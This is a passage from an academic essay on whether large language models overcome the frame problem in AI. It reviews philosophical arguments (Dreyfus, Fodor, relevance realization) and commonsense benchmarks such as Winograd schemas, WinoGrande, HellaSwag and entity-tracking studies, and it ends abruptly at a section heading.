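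The philosopher Michael Wheeler, who shares much of Dreyfus's outlook, proposed a different condition for moving between contexts. He wanted a system whose parts continuously shape one another, so that each part's contribution depends on many others. A transformer meets this condition only loosely. While it processes a text, earlier words influence later ones and lower layers influence higher ones, but not the reverse. It can react to its own output only by writing a token and reading it back.

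Salay's criticism of Dreyfus makes his argument less useful to defenders of language models. She accepts that it rules out disembodied models of thought, but denies that it rules out representations, since some researchers count the weights of a network, together with the body it controls, as representations of an embodied kind. If she is right, what matters is the body, and learned dispositions without one are not enough. (Some philosophers go further and hold that nothing can be relevant to a system that isn't alive, a view that belongs to the case for masking.)

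Defenders can instead drop Heidegger and keep the claim about storage. *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* is a precedent for this. It agrees that the original frame problem comes from using representations, but rejects eliminating them. It proposes that a system create them afresh for each context, through continual interaction between working memory, long-term memory and outside input. A transformer's vectors are similar in this respect, because a word's vector depends on both the surrounding text and the weights. This version of dissolution doesn't require a body, but it loses Dreyfus's explanation of why some things matter to a thinker and others don't.

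### Dreyfus's challenge and machine translation

Dreyfus thought that people take in ambiguous passages as wholes. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, call the task of reproducing this ability "Dreyfus' Challenge" and argue that neural networks have implicitly taken it up. Their example is "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." The first sentence could be about a bird or a movement, and the second shows which is meant.

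They use the example to compare several kinds of translation program. A program that applies grammatical rules to one sentence at a time may well translate the word as the bird. A statistical program can learn that "football" nearby makes the movement more likely, and they illustrate this with probabilities of 0.9 for the movement and 0.1 for the bird. Language models can draw on much more of the text. Centrone and colleagues think this approximates Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning is mostly its use, whereas older programs relied on fixed rules and dictionaries. They conclude that the success of language models calls Dreyfus's criticism into question, "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", that is, judging by output alone.

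The paper never mentions the frame problem, and its examples are illustrations rather than tests. Centrone and colleagues compare what the models do to a refined form of brute force, a huge search that runs in parallel on fast chips, and add that training on vast amounts of text may provide a rough substitute for understanding a problem as a whole. Neither explanation describes dissolution. A fast enough search would support the "solved" verdict, and a substitute taken from human text sounds more like "masked". The paper is good evidence against Dreyfus's pessimism about translation, but it doesn't show that the frame problem never arises for a language model.

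### Why the problem may arise for neural networks too

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple connected units can explain thinking, and philosophers debated whether it escaped the frame problem long before language models existed. One reason for doubt is that a network can carry out a symbolic process. Samuels, in *Classical Computational Models*, notes that some connectionist models may only describe how a brain could implement classical operations on symbols. Similarly, an ordinary computer can run a database even though its chips contain no sentences. So training could still have produced something that works like a list of facts in a language model, even though engineers didn't put one there.

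Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, raised a different doubt. They considered the proposal that a system could avoid the frame problem by using intrinsic representations, whose structure makes them behave like the things they represent. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, lifting the toy cup also lifts the toy spoon inside it and leaves the toy teapot where it is. On a wall map with separate pins for the cup and the spoon, moving the cup's pin would correctly leave the teapot in place but would also leave the spoon behind. An intrinsic representation of the right kind would therefore handle both an action's side effects (ramifications) and what the action leaves unchanged (persistence).

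Neural networks looked promising here because their representations are distributed, meaning each item is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such representations could encode and process large amounts of complexly structured information. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical theories. Billing (2011), in *Achilles' heel of cognitive science*, concluded more mildly that the problem applies to many connectionist models to some extent.

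The doubt about size has not held up. Language models now handle whole programs and books, far more structured information than any network could process in 1998. But Haselager and Van Rappard also asked whether the encoding is adequate, and a distributed encoding has a weakness that the toy kitchen lacks. Because patterns share units, changing one can disturb others. When the cup moves, the encoding of the teapot's colour might change too, unless training prevents it.

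Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, challenges the argument by defending classical AI. He thinks that some versions of the relevance problem seem serious only if we greatly overestimate what people can do, and that others misdescribe what classical theories are committed to. The remaining versions are hard research questions that any satisfactory account of thinking has to answer. If so, these questions can't count against sentence-like representations in particular, and replacing those representations with a neural network doesn't make the questions go away.

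The main disagreement is over what it means for a system to face the frame problem. If it means having to decide, as a separate step, what to revise, then language models probably escape the problem, but we learn little from this about how they find what is relevant. On another definition, a system faces the problem whenever its answers have to stay correct as the situation changes. No way of storing knowledge could exempt a model from that requirement, although a good one might make it easy to meet.

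### The prediction frame problem

*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) argues that language models bring back the frame problem in a new form. To predict the next token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often 30,000 to more than 100,000 of them. Even to write "garden", it scores every token instead of ignoring the irrelevant ones. Nunes and Antunes ask how a machine could make a prediction without considering all the alternatives, and they compare this to the computational version of the frame problem.

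The comparison is weaker than it looks. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, scoring every token takes about 410 million multiplications. If the model has 70 billion weights and uses each of them about once per token, that is only 0.6 per cent of the multiplications it performs. The number also stays the same however many facts the situation contains. And a token is not a fact about the world, so giving "teapot" a low probability does not amount to checking whether the teapot has moved.

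Two of their other points are more serious. The first is that the designers of a language model choose its vocabulary in advance. Modern vocabularies contain pieces of words, from which a model can spell many new ones, but Nunes and Antunes reply that this doesn't explain how it could learn what entirely new symbols mean. The second is that the weights usually stay frozen after training, so a model gets worse as the world changes and its training data goes out of date. This suggests that a model never has to decide which of its beliefs to revise because it doesn't revise them.

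A model with fixed weights receives new information as text in its context window, and text is a store of sentences. Suppose the weights reflect that a company is based in Leeds, and a user mentions that it has moved to York. The model should now change its answer about the nearest station but not its answer about the company's founder. This is Fodor's question about which beliefs to re-evaluate, and it arises even though nobody gave the model a database. If the surrounding software also keeps a file of notes, which the model rereads and edits during a long task, the system has the kind of design in which the frame problem was supposed to arise. A defender of dissolution can reply that the model responds to the whole text at once and makes no separate decision about each fact, but whether that is enough depends on how reliably the model responds.

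### The test that follows

If a language model never has to work out what an action leaves unchanged, it should not make the errors characteristic of that task. These errors are hard to distinguish from others, since a model may also get an object's colour wrong because the story is long. A test could compare two stories of equal length that both begin with someone painting an object blue. In one, people then move the object twenty times, while in the other, the same number of words describes the weather. If the model doesn't have to do anything to keep the colour fixed when the object moves, it should report the colour equally accurately in both cases. If it does worse after the moves, then it does have to keep the colour fixed through an action, and sometimes fails.

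A similar comparison works for ramifications. Two stories can be worded almost identically, except that the spoon is in the cup in one and beside it in the other. A model that works like the toy kitchen should move the spoon with the cup only in the first story, and should have no more trouble with a spoon in a cup on a tray in a box than with any other fact of similar complexity. Errors that increase with each layer of containers would count against dissolution, as would a chain of thought that needs to state at every step that the colour has not changed. If removing those statements made the model less accurate, it would be relying on something very much like frame axioms.

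## The case that the problem is only masked

People who write about a situation have usually decided what matters in it. A recipe gives the oven temperature and leaves out the colour of the kitchen walls. Anyone who learns to imitate recipes gets the benefit of that decision without having to make it. The case for masking applies this to language models:

1. Human writers select what matters and leave out most of the rest.
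2. A model that learns to predict their text learns the results of this selection.
3. It will therefore pick out what matters in situations that people have often written about.
4. Where the texts contain no guidance, the model has nothing else to go on, so it should fail.

Most of the disagreement is about the last step. A pupil who sees thousands of solved multiplications may memorise them, but she may also work out how to multiply and so solve new ones. Likewise, a model that sees the results of so much selection might learn how to select. The prediction that it will fail assumes that it has learned only the results.

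### What a model takes over from text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, described these systems as mathematical models of how words are distributed in human writing. In his view, someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon, or where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, is really asking which words are likely to come next in such writing. The first answer is true because of an event on the Moon and the second because of a novel, but this difference plays no part in how the model produces them. Only the people who ask the questions or who supplied the training text can see it.

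Saying that a model predicts text describes its task but leaves open what the task requires. For example, being able to do arithmetic helps a model predict the answers at the back of an arithmetic book. Shanahan himself accepts that models encode knowledge of the everyday world that no encyclopedia contains.

Other papers start from the same dependence on text but reach different verdicts. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) treats language as a self-contained universe of texts, and a language model as a successful model of that universe rather than a poor model of a mind in the physical world. On this view, it is a mistake to complain that the model has no picture of the kitchen. But someone who asks a model where the spoon is wants an answer about the physical spoon, not about texts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models sidestep the frame problem. They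 go straight to the plausible continuations, guided by the conventions and expectations in billions of human documents, whereas older programs explored every conceivable course of events. That is closer to "dissolved" than to "masked". To show that the problem is only masked, one must also show that the model's sense of what matters fails in situations those conventions don't cover.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, expects language models to make fluent mistakes when a task depends on facts they have no independent access to. Suppose a report puts the amount of lead in a sample at 3.2 mg. If the figure came from a calibrated instrument, its logs, reference standards and later checks could expose an error. A model working from text alone might write the same figure because such reports usually contain figures like it. The sentence would mean the same thing and might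 still be true, but no fact about the sample would have influenced it. The model benefits from corrections people made before its training, but it has no way to detect a new discrepancy.

The argument is weaker for a model with tools, because a model that runs its own code, reads the error message and revises the code is responding to something no human writer selected for it.

### Patterns of language use

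Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023), in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, give a fuller account of what the models take from human language. They begin with an answer GPT-3 wrote to a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. The answer describes feeling more anxious than usual and having intrusive thoughts about the virus.

Durt and colleagues think such output has a lot to do with patterns in how people use language, and little to do with any similarity between models and people. People use familiar phrases and sequences of ideas to make sense of their experiences, and in doing so gradually change the phrases and sequences they share. The paper compares language to a glove that hands have shaped and that now guides how hands can move. A language model's output is the same glove, moved electronically with no hand inside. The output also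 resembles a collage, whose pieces all come from earlier works but whose arrangement can be new and make sense.

Marvin Minsky expected that a few million facts about objects would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought the real problem was knowing which of those facts were relevant in a given situation. Durt and colleagues reply that, in a pragmatic sense of "knowing", language models "seem to know which facts are relevant" in many situations, though not all. They see no reason to doubt that this ability will keep improving.

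This concession separates their view from the strict claim that the problem is only masked. They deny that the models understand anything, but they don't deny that the models can find what matters. Their account also doesn't imply that the models must fail in situations that nobody has described, since recombined patterns may well fit those too. The title of an earlier draft, *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, describes their target more exactly.

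Parts of Durt and colleagues' account, however, support the charge of masking. They note that statistical methods favour frequent associations. When asked about its fears, Google's model LaMDA generated a reply describing a very deep fear of being shut down, and such replies led a Google engineer to believe that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues trace the reply to an old cliché, familiar from the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If frequency stands in for relevance, a model will tend to produce the usual association even when an unusual one matters more.

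Proponents of this view also observe that readers fill in missing context. A model's instructions for moving a cup may look sensible because the reader assumes, probably without noticing, that one would take the spoon out first. A test in which a machine follows the instructions exactly would reveal the missing step.

### Hollow words

*On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer whom commenters call Marcello, comes closer to the strict claim. Marcello argues that language models produce "hollow words", which have no picture of the world behind them except what the model can borrow from patterns in its training text. Marcello uses the chess term "board vision" for the missing ability to picture the state of things and how an action would change it.

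Marcello gave ChatGPT the names of two famous players and an opening move, and let it write the rest of the game. The first nine moves looked fairly normal. On move 10, Black put a bishop where a white pawn could take it, and neither side reacted. On move 14, Black illegally exposed its king to check by advancing a pawn that had been shielding it from a white bishop. That bishop had stood on the same square since move 3, and the pawn that could have taken Black's bishop had not moved since move 7. Both times, ChatGPT overlooked a piece that had stayed where it was, which makes the game a small example of the persistence version of the frame problem.

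Marcello argues that a bare list of moves doesn't clearly reflect the structure of the game, so the model can't rely on it for a picture of the board. On this account, asking a model to think step by step helps because it leads to a kind of writing that describes the relevant facts in more detail.

ChatGPT also wrote Marcello a story about Harold, a goose who fails to prevent the end of the world. The darkness consumes Harold and the world ends, but in the last paragraph those who heard his story still remember his bravery. Stories about fallen heroes often end like this, and very few texts describe a world with nobody left in it. Suppose that people remember the hero in 999 such stories out of 1,000, and that nobody survives in the other one. A model that always predicts that people remember the hero would be wrong about one story in 1,000. Checking for survivors would hardly improve its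 predictions, so training would do little to encourage it.

These are two samples from an early version of ChatGPT, and Marcello needed a second look to spot the mistake about Harold. Commenters disagreed about what the samples showed. One argued that ChatGPT could identify the error in the story. Another replied that someone first had to tell it that the story contained an error and which paragraph to check, and that it would invent errors in a consistent story if asked. A third thought that people would also struggle to keep track of a chessboard at one second per token, though expert blindfold chess players can do something close to it.

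A later comment reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, played at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player, and made about 5 illegal moves in 8,205. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't form a picture of the board from move lists. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded, so the model can't have copied all its moves. A defender of masking can reply that the model had many recorded games to learn from, but if those games taught it to play legally in new positions, it learned more from them than memorized moves.

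### Whether relevance requires a living thing

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that working out what is relevant is not a computation. If they are right, no amount of text or training would enable a language model to do it.

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between small worlds, such as chess, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where problems are vague and the important cues are often scarce or misleading. Organisms live in a large world, so they have to make a problem definite before they can reason about it, a process the paper calls relevance realization. Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm can't do this because it always works within a frame that programmers have supplied, directly or indirectly.

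The algorithm also could not find the right frame by searching. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter in a large world, so there is no well-defined set to search. The features that matter in different situations share no property by which an algorithm could recognise them. And the search would itself need a frame, which leads to a regress like the one Dreyfus described.

On this account, organisms escape the problem because they have goals of their own. A cell dies if it stops producing the parts that keep it alive, so some things are good or bad for it. Even a bacterium that swims towards sugar is responding to what matters for its survival. An algorithm has nothing at stake, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance. Taken literally, this would mean the problem is dissolved, but they belong with the defenders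 of masking because they regard any appearance of relevance in an algorithm's behaviour as superficial mimicry.

The premise that nobody can list the relevant features is plausible, but a system may respond to features nobody listed. A model's designers fix its vocabulary, but with 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and some of them describe situations that no engineer foresaw.

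The claim about frames is also hard to apply consistently. If what a model learns in training counts as a frame from outside, then what a bacterium inherits from evolution seems to count too. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's swimming as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility, but still count it as relevance realization. Inherited dispositions stop the regress by letting the bacterium respond without first searching for a frame, and trained dispositions might do the same for a model. The bacterium must therefore differ from the model in having goals of its own.

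Arguably, nothing matters to a language model in the way that food matters to a bacterium. But one can find what is relevant to somebody else's goal. When a pharmacist checks whether two medicines interact, the interaction is relevant because of the customer's health, not the pharmacist's own goals. Having a goal is not enough either, since Dennett's robots had one and still failed to work out in time what mattered.

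Jaeger and colleagues also draw an analogy with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove every true statement. They expect that the large world cannot be completely formalised either. Even if they are right, that doesn't show which judgements an algorithm can't make. Calculators add correctly although arithmetic is incomplete, and an algorithm might find what matters in an ordinary kitchen without capturing everything about relevance.

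Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, give further reasons for caution. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about models of physical systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. But these proofs rely on some form of infinity, and nobody has shown that anything in nature is undecidable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also distinguish between being a computation and being something that a computer can model. A Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning weights, is not following an algorithm, yet one can calculate what it will do. So even if thinking isn't computation, a computer might reproduce its results. (They are not defending the view that the mind is a computer, and they take non-algorithmic accounts of life and cognition seriously.)

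An online review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper's argument relies on classical notions of computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information. This objection does little to shield language models from the argument, because they run on ordinary digital computers.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* instead uses the success of language models against theories that tie relevance to life. It argues that either the models can make sense of things without a living body, or their command of language doesn't require making sense of things. Durt and colleagues in effect chose the second option, but *Sense-Making Reconsidered* chooses the first, because separating competence from sense-making would weaken the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience. The dilemma is real, but it depends on the models having overcome the commonsense knowledge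 problem in practice, which only test results can establish.

### What the strict claim predicts

If language models only borrow relevance from human writing, they should make more errors about things that people rarely write down. Some facts go unwritten because they are unusual, and others because they are too obvious to mention. Hardly anyone writes that a cup still has its handle after someone carries it outside. But a text may imply this if someone later picks the cup up by its handle. A better test would therefore ask what happens when ordinary objects are combined in ways that hardly anyone has described. These questions should be no harder for people than familiar ones.

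If a model's judgement of what matters is borrowed from phrases rather than based on the situation, its answers should also be sensitive to wording, even when the situation stays the same. A possible example is Alexander's question about the lost keys, which a version of GPT-3 got right only when it was worded more plainly. People are sensitive to wording too, so the test is whether the model's answers vary more than theirs across the same paraphrases.

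Errors should be especially common where a familiar cue points the wrong way. One could rewrite Dennett's fable so that the bomb is bolted to the floor and only the battery is on the wagon. Pulling the wagon out is now correct, but a model that relies on the published story should tend to warn that the bomb will come too. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number, because a model that has merely lost track of a long text has no particular reason to err towards the famous version.

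Because of contamination, standard questions about the frame problem, like the prompt in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, are of little use for testing these predictions.

### The moving target

Critics of language models tend to replace each example that a model solves with a harder one. Marcus followed his list of GPT-2's failures with a list of GPT-3's, and while ChatGPT made illegal chess moves, another model later made almost none. If critics take every success to show that the answer was in the training text, and every failure to show that it wasn't, then no result could count against their claim that the problem is only masked.

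Critics can reasonably replace their examples, since published ones soon lose their value as tests. It is a problem, though, if they also change their reason for expecting failure. A critic who first predicts that models will fail at chess because move lists don't describe the board, and later explains their success by the huge number of move lists, has changed the theory as well as the example.

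The view can be refuted once its defenders specify how to measure unfamiliarity and how large a drop in accuracy they predict. If the training data are open, researchers could count the passages that connect the relevant fact with the kind of situation in question. If not, they could use events that happened after training or objects invented for the test. Suppose people score 90 per cent on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. A model that scored 90 per cent on the familiar questions and 60 per cent on the unfamiliar ones would support the view. If models instead scored about 90 and 88 per cent on many such tests, and their errors showed no bias towards familiar answers, the view would be false for questions of that kind.

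Reynolds proposes similarly strict tests for predictions about what helps a model. Access to records should help most when a record is missing, and comparing several of the model's own answers should help most when the problem is inconsistency. It would count against the account if every aid improved every task equally. The account should also predict the results of new combinations of aids and tasks better than a simpler one based only on how much relevant information the system received, and its concepts should not be revised after the results are in.

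Jaeger and colleagues' argument is harder to test, because they accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization. But they also say that an algorithm can't solve problems that its rules have not "precoded", explicitly or implicitly. That would be testable if they said what counts as implicit precoding. If it includes everything a model learns from text, then no correct answer could count against them, and the remaining dispute is whether a competence learned from others is genuine.

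## What commonsense test scores show

Researchers have mostly tested common sense in language models with large sets of short questions about everyday life. The most useful ones for the frame problem are those where changing a single detail changes the answer, because a model that has solved the problem should respond to the details that matter. Hector Levesque, who had also worked with Reiter on the logic of actions, proposed a test of this kind in 2010. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and its best-known example is a pair of sentences:

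- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

A program gets one of the two sentences and has to identify what "it" refers to. People choose the trophy in the first and the suitcase in the second, ideally without noticing the ambiguity.

### How the Winograd Schema Challenge fell

Since the sentences differ in only one word, many shortcuts fail. A program that always picks the nearer noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word is enough to reveal the answer. For example, if some women stopped taking pills because "they" were carcinogenic, "they" can only be the pills. He also excluded a pair about a racecar passing a school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. Without these shortcuts, a program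 would apparently have to know that a thing must be smaller than its container, and apply that to the sentence.

Six programs entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58 per cent on 60 pronoun problems. In 2019, language models with extra training on similar problems reached 72.5 per cent on the 273 standard sentences in May and 90.1 per cent in November. People score about 92 per cent on such sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report these results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* and conclude that the challenge was not an adequate test of common sense, although two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to develop it.

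Other researchers have proposed three explanations for the high scores: lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and leakage from the training text. Marking each sentence separately is lenient because a model that gets 90 per cent of the sentences right could still fail on one half of every fifth pair, missing the effect of the word that changes the answer.

Clues left in the test sentences explain less of the models' scores. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired, and repairs are mentioned with roofs far more often than with trees. One study found such clues in 37 of the 273 sentences. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent, so the models must have used something more, though it may have been subtler associations.

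Another version of the challenge, called WNLI, used previously unreleased schemas for its test questions, and a model scored 89 per cent on it in June 2019. The model therefore could not have simply memorised the answers, but its training data contained similar sentences, so it may have drawn on those.

Kocijan and colleagues think their main mistake was to assume that a machine must use common sense to resolve pronouns because people do. They also point out that models which chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for the choice. In 2022 that was a good reason to doubt that the models were using common sense, though the finding concerns older models than today's.

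WinoGrande was an attempt to repair the challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used an automatic filter to remove those with statistical clues. The filter trained many simple classifiers on a language model's numerical representations of the sentences and discarded sentences that most of the classifiers solved, which left 12,282.

The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the remaining sentences had no partner, and so lacked the safeguard of Levesque's paired design. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. In another, the tablecloths are described as square, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. A later model scored 91.2 per cent on WinoGrande,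 compared with 94 per cent for people.

### Commonsense tests in 2025 and 2026

A test is saturated when the best scores are so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) collects evidence that more and more AI benchmarks are becoming saturated. The older commonsense tests are close to saturation. *WinoWhat* (2025), which rewords WinoGrande's sentences, lists a score of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

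Faulty questions matter more when scores are this high. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set of HellaSwag, a popular test in which a model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible of four endings. They compared a sample of its judgements with people's. In 85.1 per cent of the questions, Gemini rated at least one wrong ending utterly implausible, such as advice to improve a car seat's colour by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It rated more than one ending correct in 8 per cent. A difference of two or three points between models that score above 90 per cent therefore means little.

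Chizhov and colleagues then showed the models only the four endings, without the scene. About 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same, including some wrong ones. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, chose correctly about 92 per cent of the time with the scene and 70 per cent without it, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Most of its score therefore doesn't measure whether it can tell what matters in a situation.

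But the same figures contain some evidence in the model's favour, because the scene clearly made a difference on some questions. Qwen got 30 per cent of the questions wrong from the endings alone, and it answered about five in six of those correctly once it saw the scene.

Contamination could produce a similar pattern, because a model that had memorised the correct endings would recognise them without the scene. Chizhov and colleagues argue that the faults in the questions explain the result better. Contamination is still hard to rule out for tests like these. WinoGrande's creators kept the test answers private, so, as *WinoWhat* notes, researchers usually report scores on 1,267 validation sentences, whose answers are public.

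Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 models four commonsense tests, including WinoGrande and HellaSwag, and a repaired version of each. They also gave the models eight other tasks that rely on unstated everyday knowledge, such as understanding an indirect request. If the commonsense tests measure a general ability, models that do well on them should also do well on these tasks. To separate common sense from general quality, they first predicted performance on the eight tasks from a model's size and its results on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, then checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved the predictions. They predicted each model family's results using a formula fitted to the other families.

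The commonsense scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the eight tasks, and the repaired tests predicted no better than the originals. The scores were most useful for a task about characters' false beliefs and for TRIP, which resembles the persistence version of the frame problem because it requires tracking the physical state of objects and the consequences of actions. The TRIP result suggests that a commonsense score carries some information about state tracking, but much less about common sense in general. All 23 models were open-weight, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and some of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so the pattern may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

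### What the tests leave out

Davis later surveyed 139 commonsense benchmarks. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), he found widespread errors in the answer keys, narrow coverage, and uncertainty about what the tests were meant to measure. The Winograd schemas illustrate the narrow coverage. Kocijan and colleagues note that only one schema involves reasoning about one person's beliefs about another's beliefs, and that the schemas hardly mention crafts or farming. These gaps were unintentional. Natural-sounding pairs are so hard to write that Davis managed only about three an hour, and he had to use whatever subjects worked.

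Some common sense is also too obvious for people to notice. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, Davis gives the example of a word problem in which George hands Harriet 31 cents. Solving it requires knowing that Harriet now has the money and George no longer does. People use this knowledge without thinking and see only the arithmetic as difficult. The writer of a commonsense test could easily overlook such facts, and many of the facts that make up the persistence version are of this kind.

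For the relevance version of the frame problem, the more important limitation is that a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so a model never has to think of one. Kocijan and colleagues found almost no commonsense benchmarks that allowed free answers, and suggested tasks such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it. Test designers avoided such tasks because they are harder to mark. In a 2024 *Nature* comment, *Can AI have common sense?*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues argue that language models have reopened the debate about the limits of machine intelligence and that settling it requires new benchmarks of what reasoning consists of. An earlier comment, *Designing a strong test for measuring true common-sense reasoning*, called for methods that go beyond question answering and are grounded in a theory of common sense.

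A multiple-choice test can still leave the model to decide which property matters if the question doesn't specify it. xcorr's 2023 blog post *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to pick the odd one out of three objects. Any choice can be defended, but people tend to agree on which similarity matters. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, most people picked the peel, the only natural object. GPT-4 picked the anchor because it was heavy. Overall, it matched the most common human choice 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and the best possible score was about 92 per cent. The people had seen pictures, while GPT-4 had only words, which may explain part of the gap.

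### A direct test of the frame problem

The independent researcher Shoko Oka tested language models directly on the frame problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The model plays a city guide and reads ten facts, including that an apartment building could collapse at any moment, a car has broken down in the street, the trains are delayed, and mimosa is in bloom in a park. It has to say which facts affect a visitor's route to the library and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. The same prompt adds that the path near a café has closed and that the visitor would like to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the café and the train delays now matter more.

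Oka ran this prompt five times on each of 13 models, one of which was a compressed version of another. GPT-4o marked the answers from 0 to 10 on each of six criteria, for a maximum of 60 points. One criterion was how well the model selected relevant information.

| Model | Mean total (out of 60) | Marks for selecting relevant information (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 | 9–10 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 8–9 |
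| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 7–8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 7–8 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 6 |
| Phi 3, compressed | 19.0 | 10 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 7 |

Oka concludes cautiously that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to the frame problem. The ranking of the totals is believable, since the weakest models repeated themselves or wrote computer code instead of directions. But the marks for relevance, the criterion closest to the frame problem, are not believable, because GPT-4o gave them for mentioning facts, whether or not the model had sorted them. The compressed Phi 3 got full marks five times for listing facts from the prompt, although it never started on the route, according to GPT-4o's own comments. GPT-4o also praised it for listing all eight of the user's constraints, when the prompt contains ten facts. TinyLlama got as many marks for relevance as Claude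 did in three of its five trials, for a list that turned into an endless loop about a park.

GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. Oka hid the models' names from it, and it ranked o3 above itself, so it did not simply favour its own answers. It may still have given higher marks to another OpenAI model because of its style than to Google's and Anthropic's models, but we can't tell without human markers. Oka acknowledges that the marking needs checking against human judgement.

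Nobody gave the task to people, so it is unclear whether a competent guide would score above or below 53.6. The prompt contains no map, and the library could be next to the collapsing building or across the city from it. There is also no answer key listing the relevant facts. GPT-4o criticised its own answers as inconsistent about flashing windows in a distant building, but two sensible people might disagree about those too. Five repetitions of one scenario can show how consistent a model is on that scenario, but not how well it would do on another. Phi 3 produced the same answer every time, so its repetitions don't show even that.

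Better marking would not remove the main limitation, which is that Oka's prompt supplies all the candidate facts. There are only ten, plus the update, so a model can consider each in turn. R2D1, the robot that was still sorting implications when the bomb went off, would have had time to do the same. Dennett and Fodor asked how a thinker gets from everything it knows to a short list like this one. A real guide might ask whether the library is open today, but that is not on the list, and none of the six criteria specifically rewards a model for raising it. The test measures how well a model filters the facts it is given, which is the easier part of the relevance version.

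### What a high score says about each verdict

A model that had solved the frame problem would do well on the Winograd schemas, so the programs of 2016, which did poorly, had not solved it. But a high score wouldn't establish much, because the schemas are so short. The trophy sentence contains no series of actions to keep track of, and the model has only two nouns to choose between. Solving the frame problem also requires reliability over long stories and in odd cases, which a one-sentence question can't measure.

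Scores on the challenge can't alone settle whether the frame problem has dissolved. Someone who thinks it has might point out that people expected a machine to need to look up and apply facts about sizes and containers, yet language models succeeded although nobody had given them such facts to look up. But a model that had learned in training to look up such facts would also answer "the trophy".

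High scores on published tests are not evidence for or against masking, since we would expect them whether models had solved, dissolved or only masked the frame problem. New questions are more informative. As of 2022, Davis had another 60 Winograd schemas that he had never published. A high score on those would show that a model can handle new sentences of a familiar type, but a fair test of masking has to change the situation as well as the sentence.

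## Keeping track of what an action leaves unchanged

Suppose there are seven boxes with objects in them, and someone moves a book from box 1 to box 2. A program that ignored the move and repeated the opening description would be wrong about those two boxes and right about the other five, a score of 71 per cent. A program that updated boxes 1 and 2 correctly but needlessly swapped the contents of boxes 6 and 7 would get the same score. The first program fails to record a change, while the second makes the kind of error that frame axioms exist to prevent. An overall score cannot distinguish them, so a test of the persistence version of the frame problem has to score changed and unchanged facts separately.

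Overall scores have been misleading. In 2021, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to read the contents of seven beakers from a language model's internal vectors as the model processed a text about people pouring and draining liquids. The classifier was right 75 to 76 per cent of the time. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found that the beaker was in its starting state in 62.7 per cent of cases. In many others it was empty, which could be inferred from a single instruction to drain it. These easy cases made up 87.6 per cent of the data. The classifier got 86.8 per cent of them right, but only 3.1 per cent of the cases in which it had to follow the changes.

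### Three ways to go wrong

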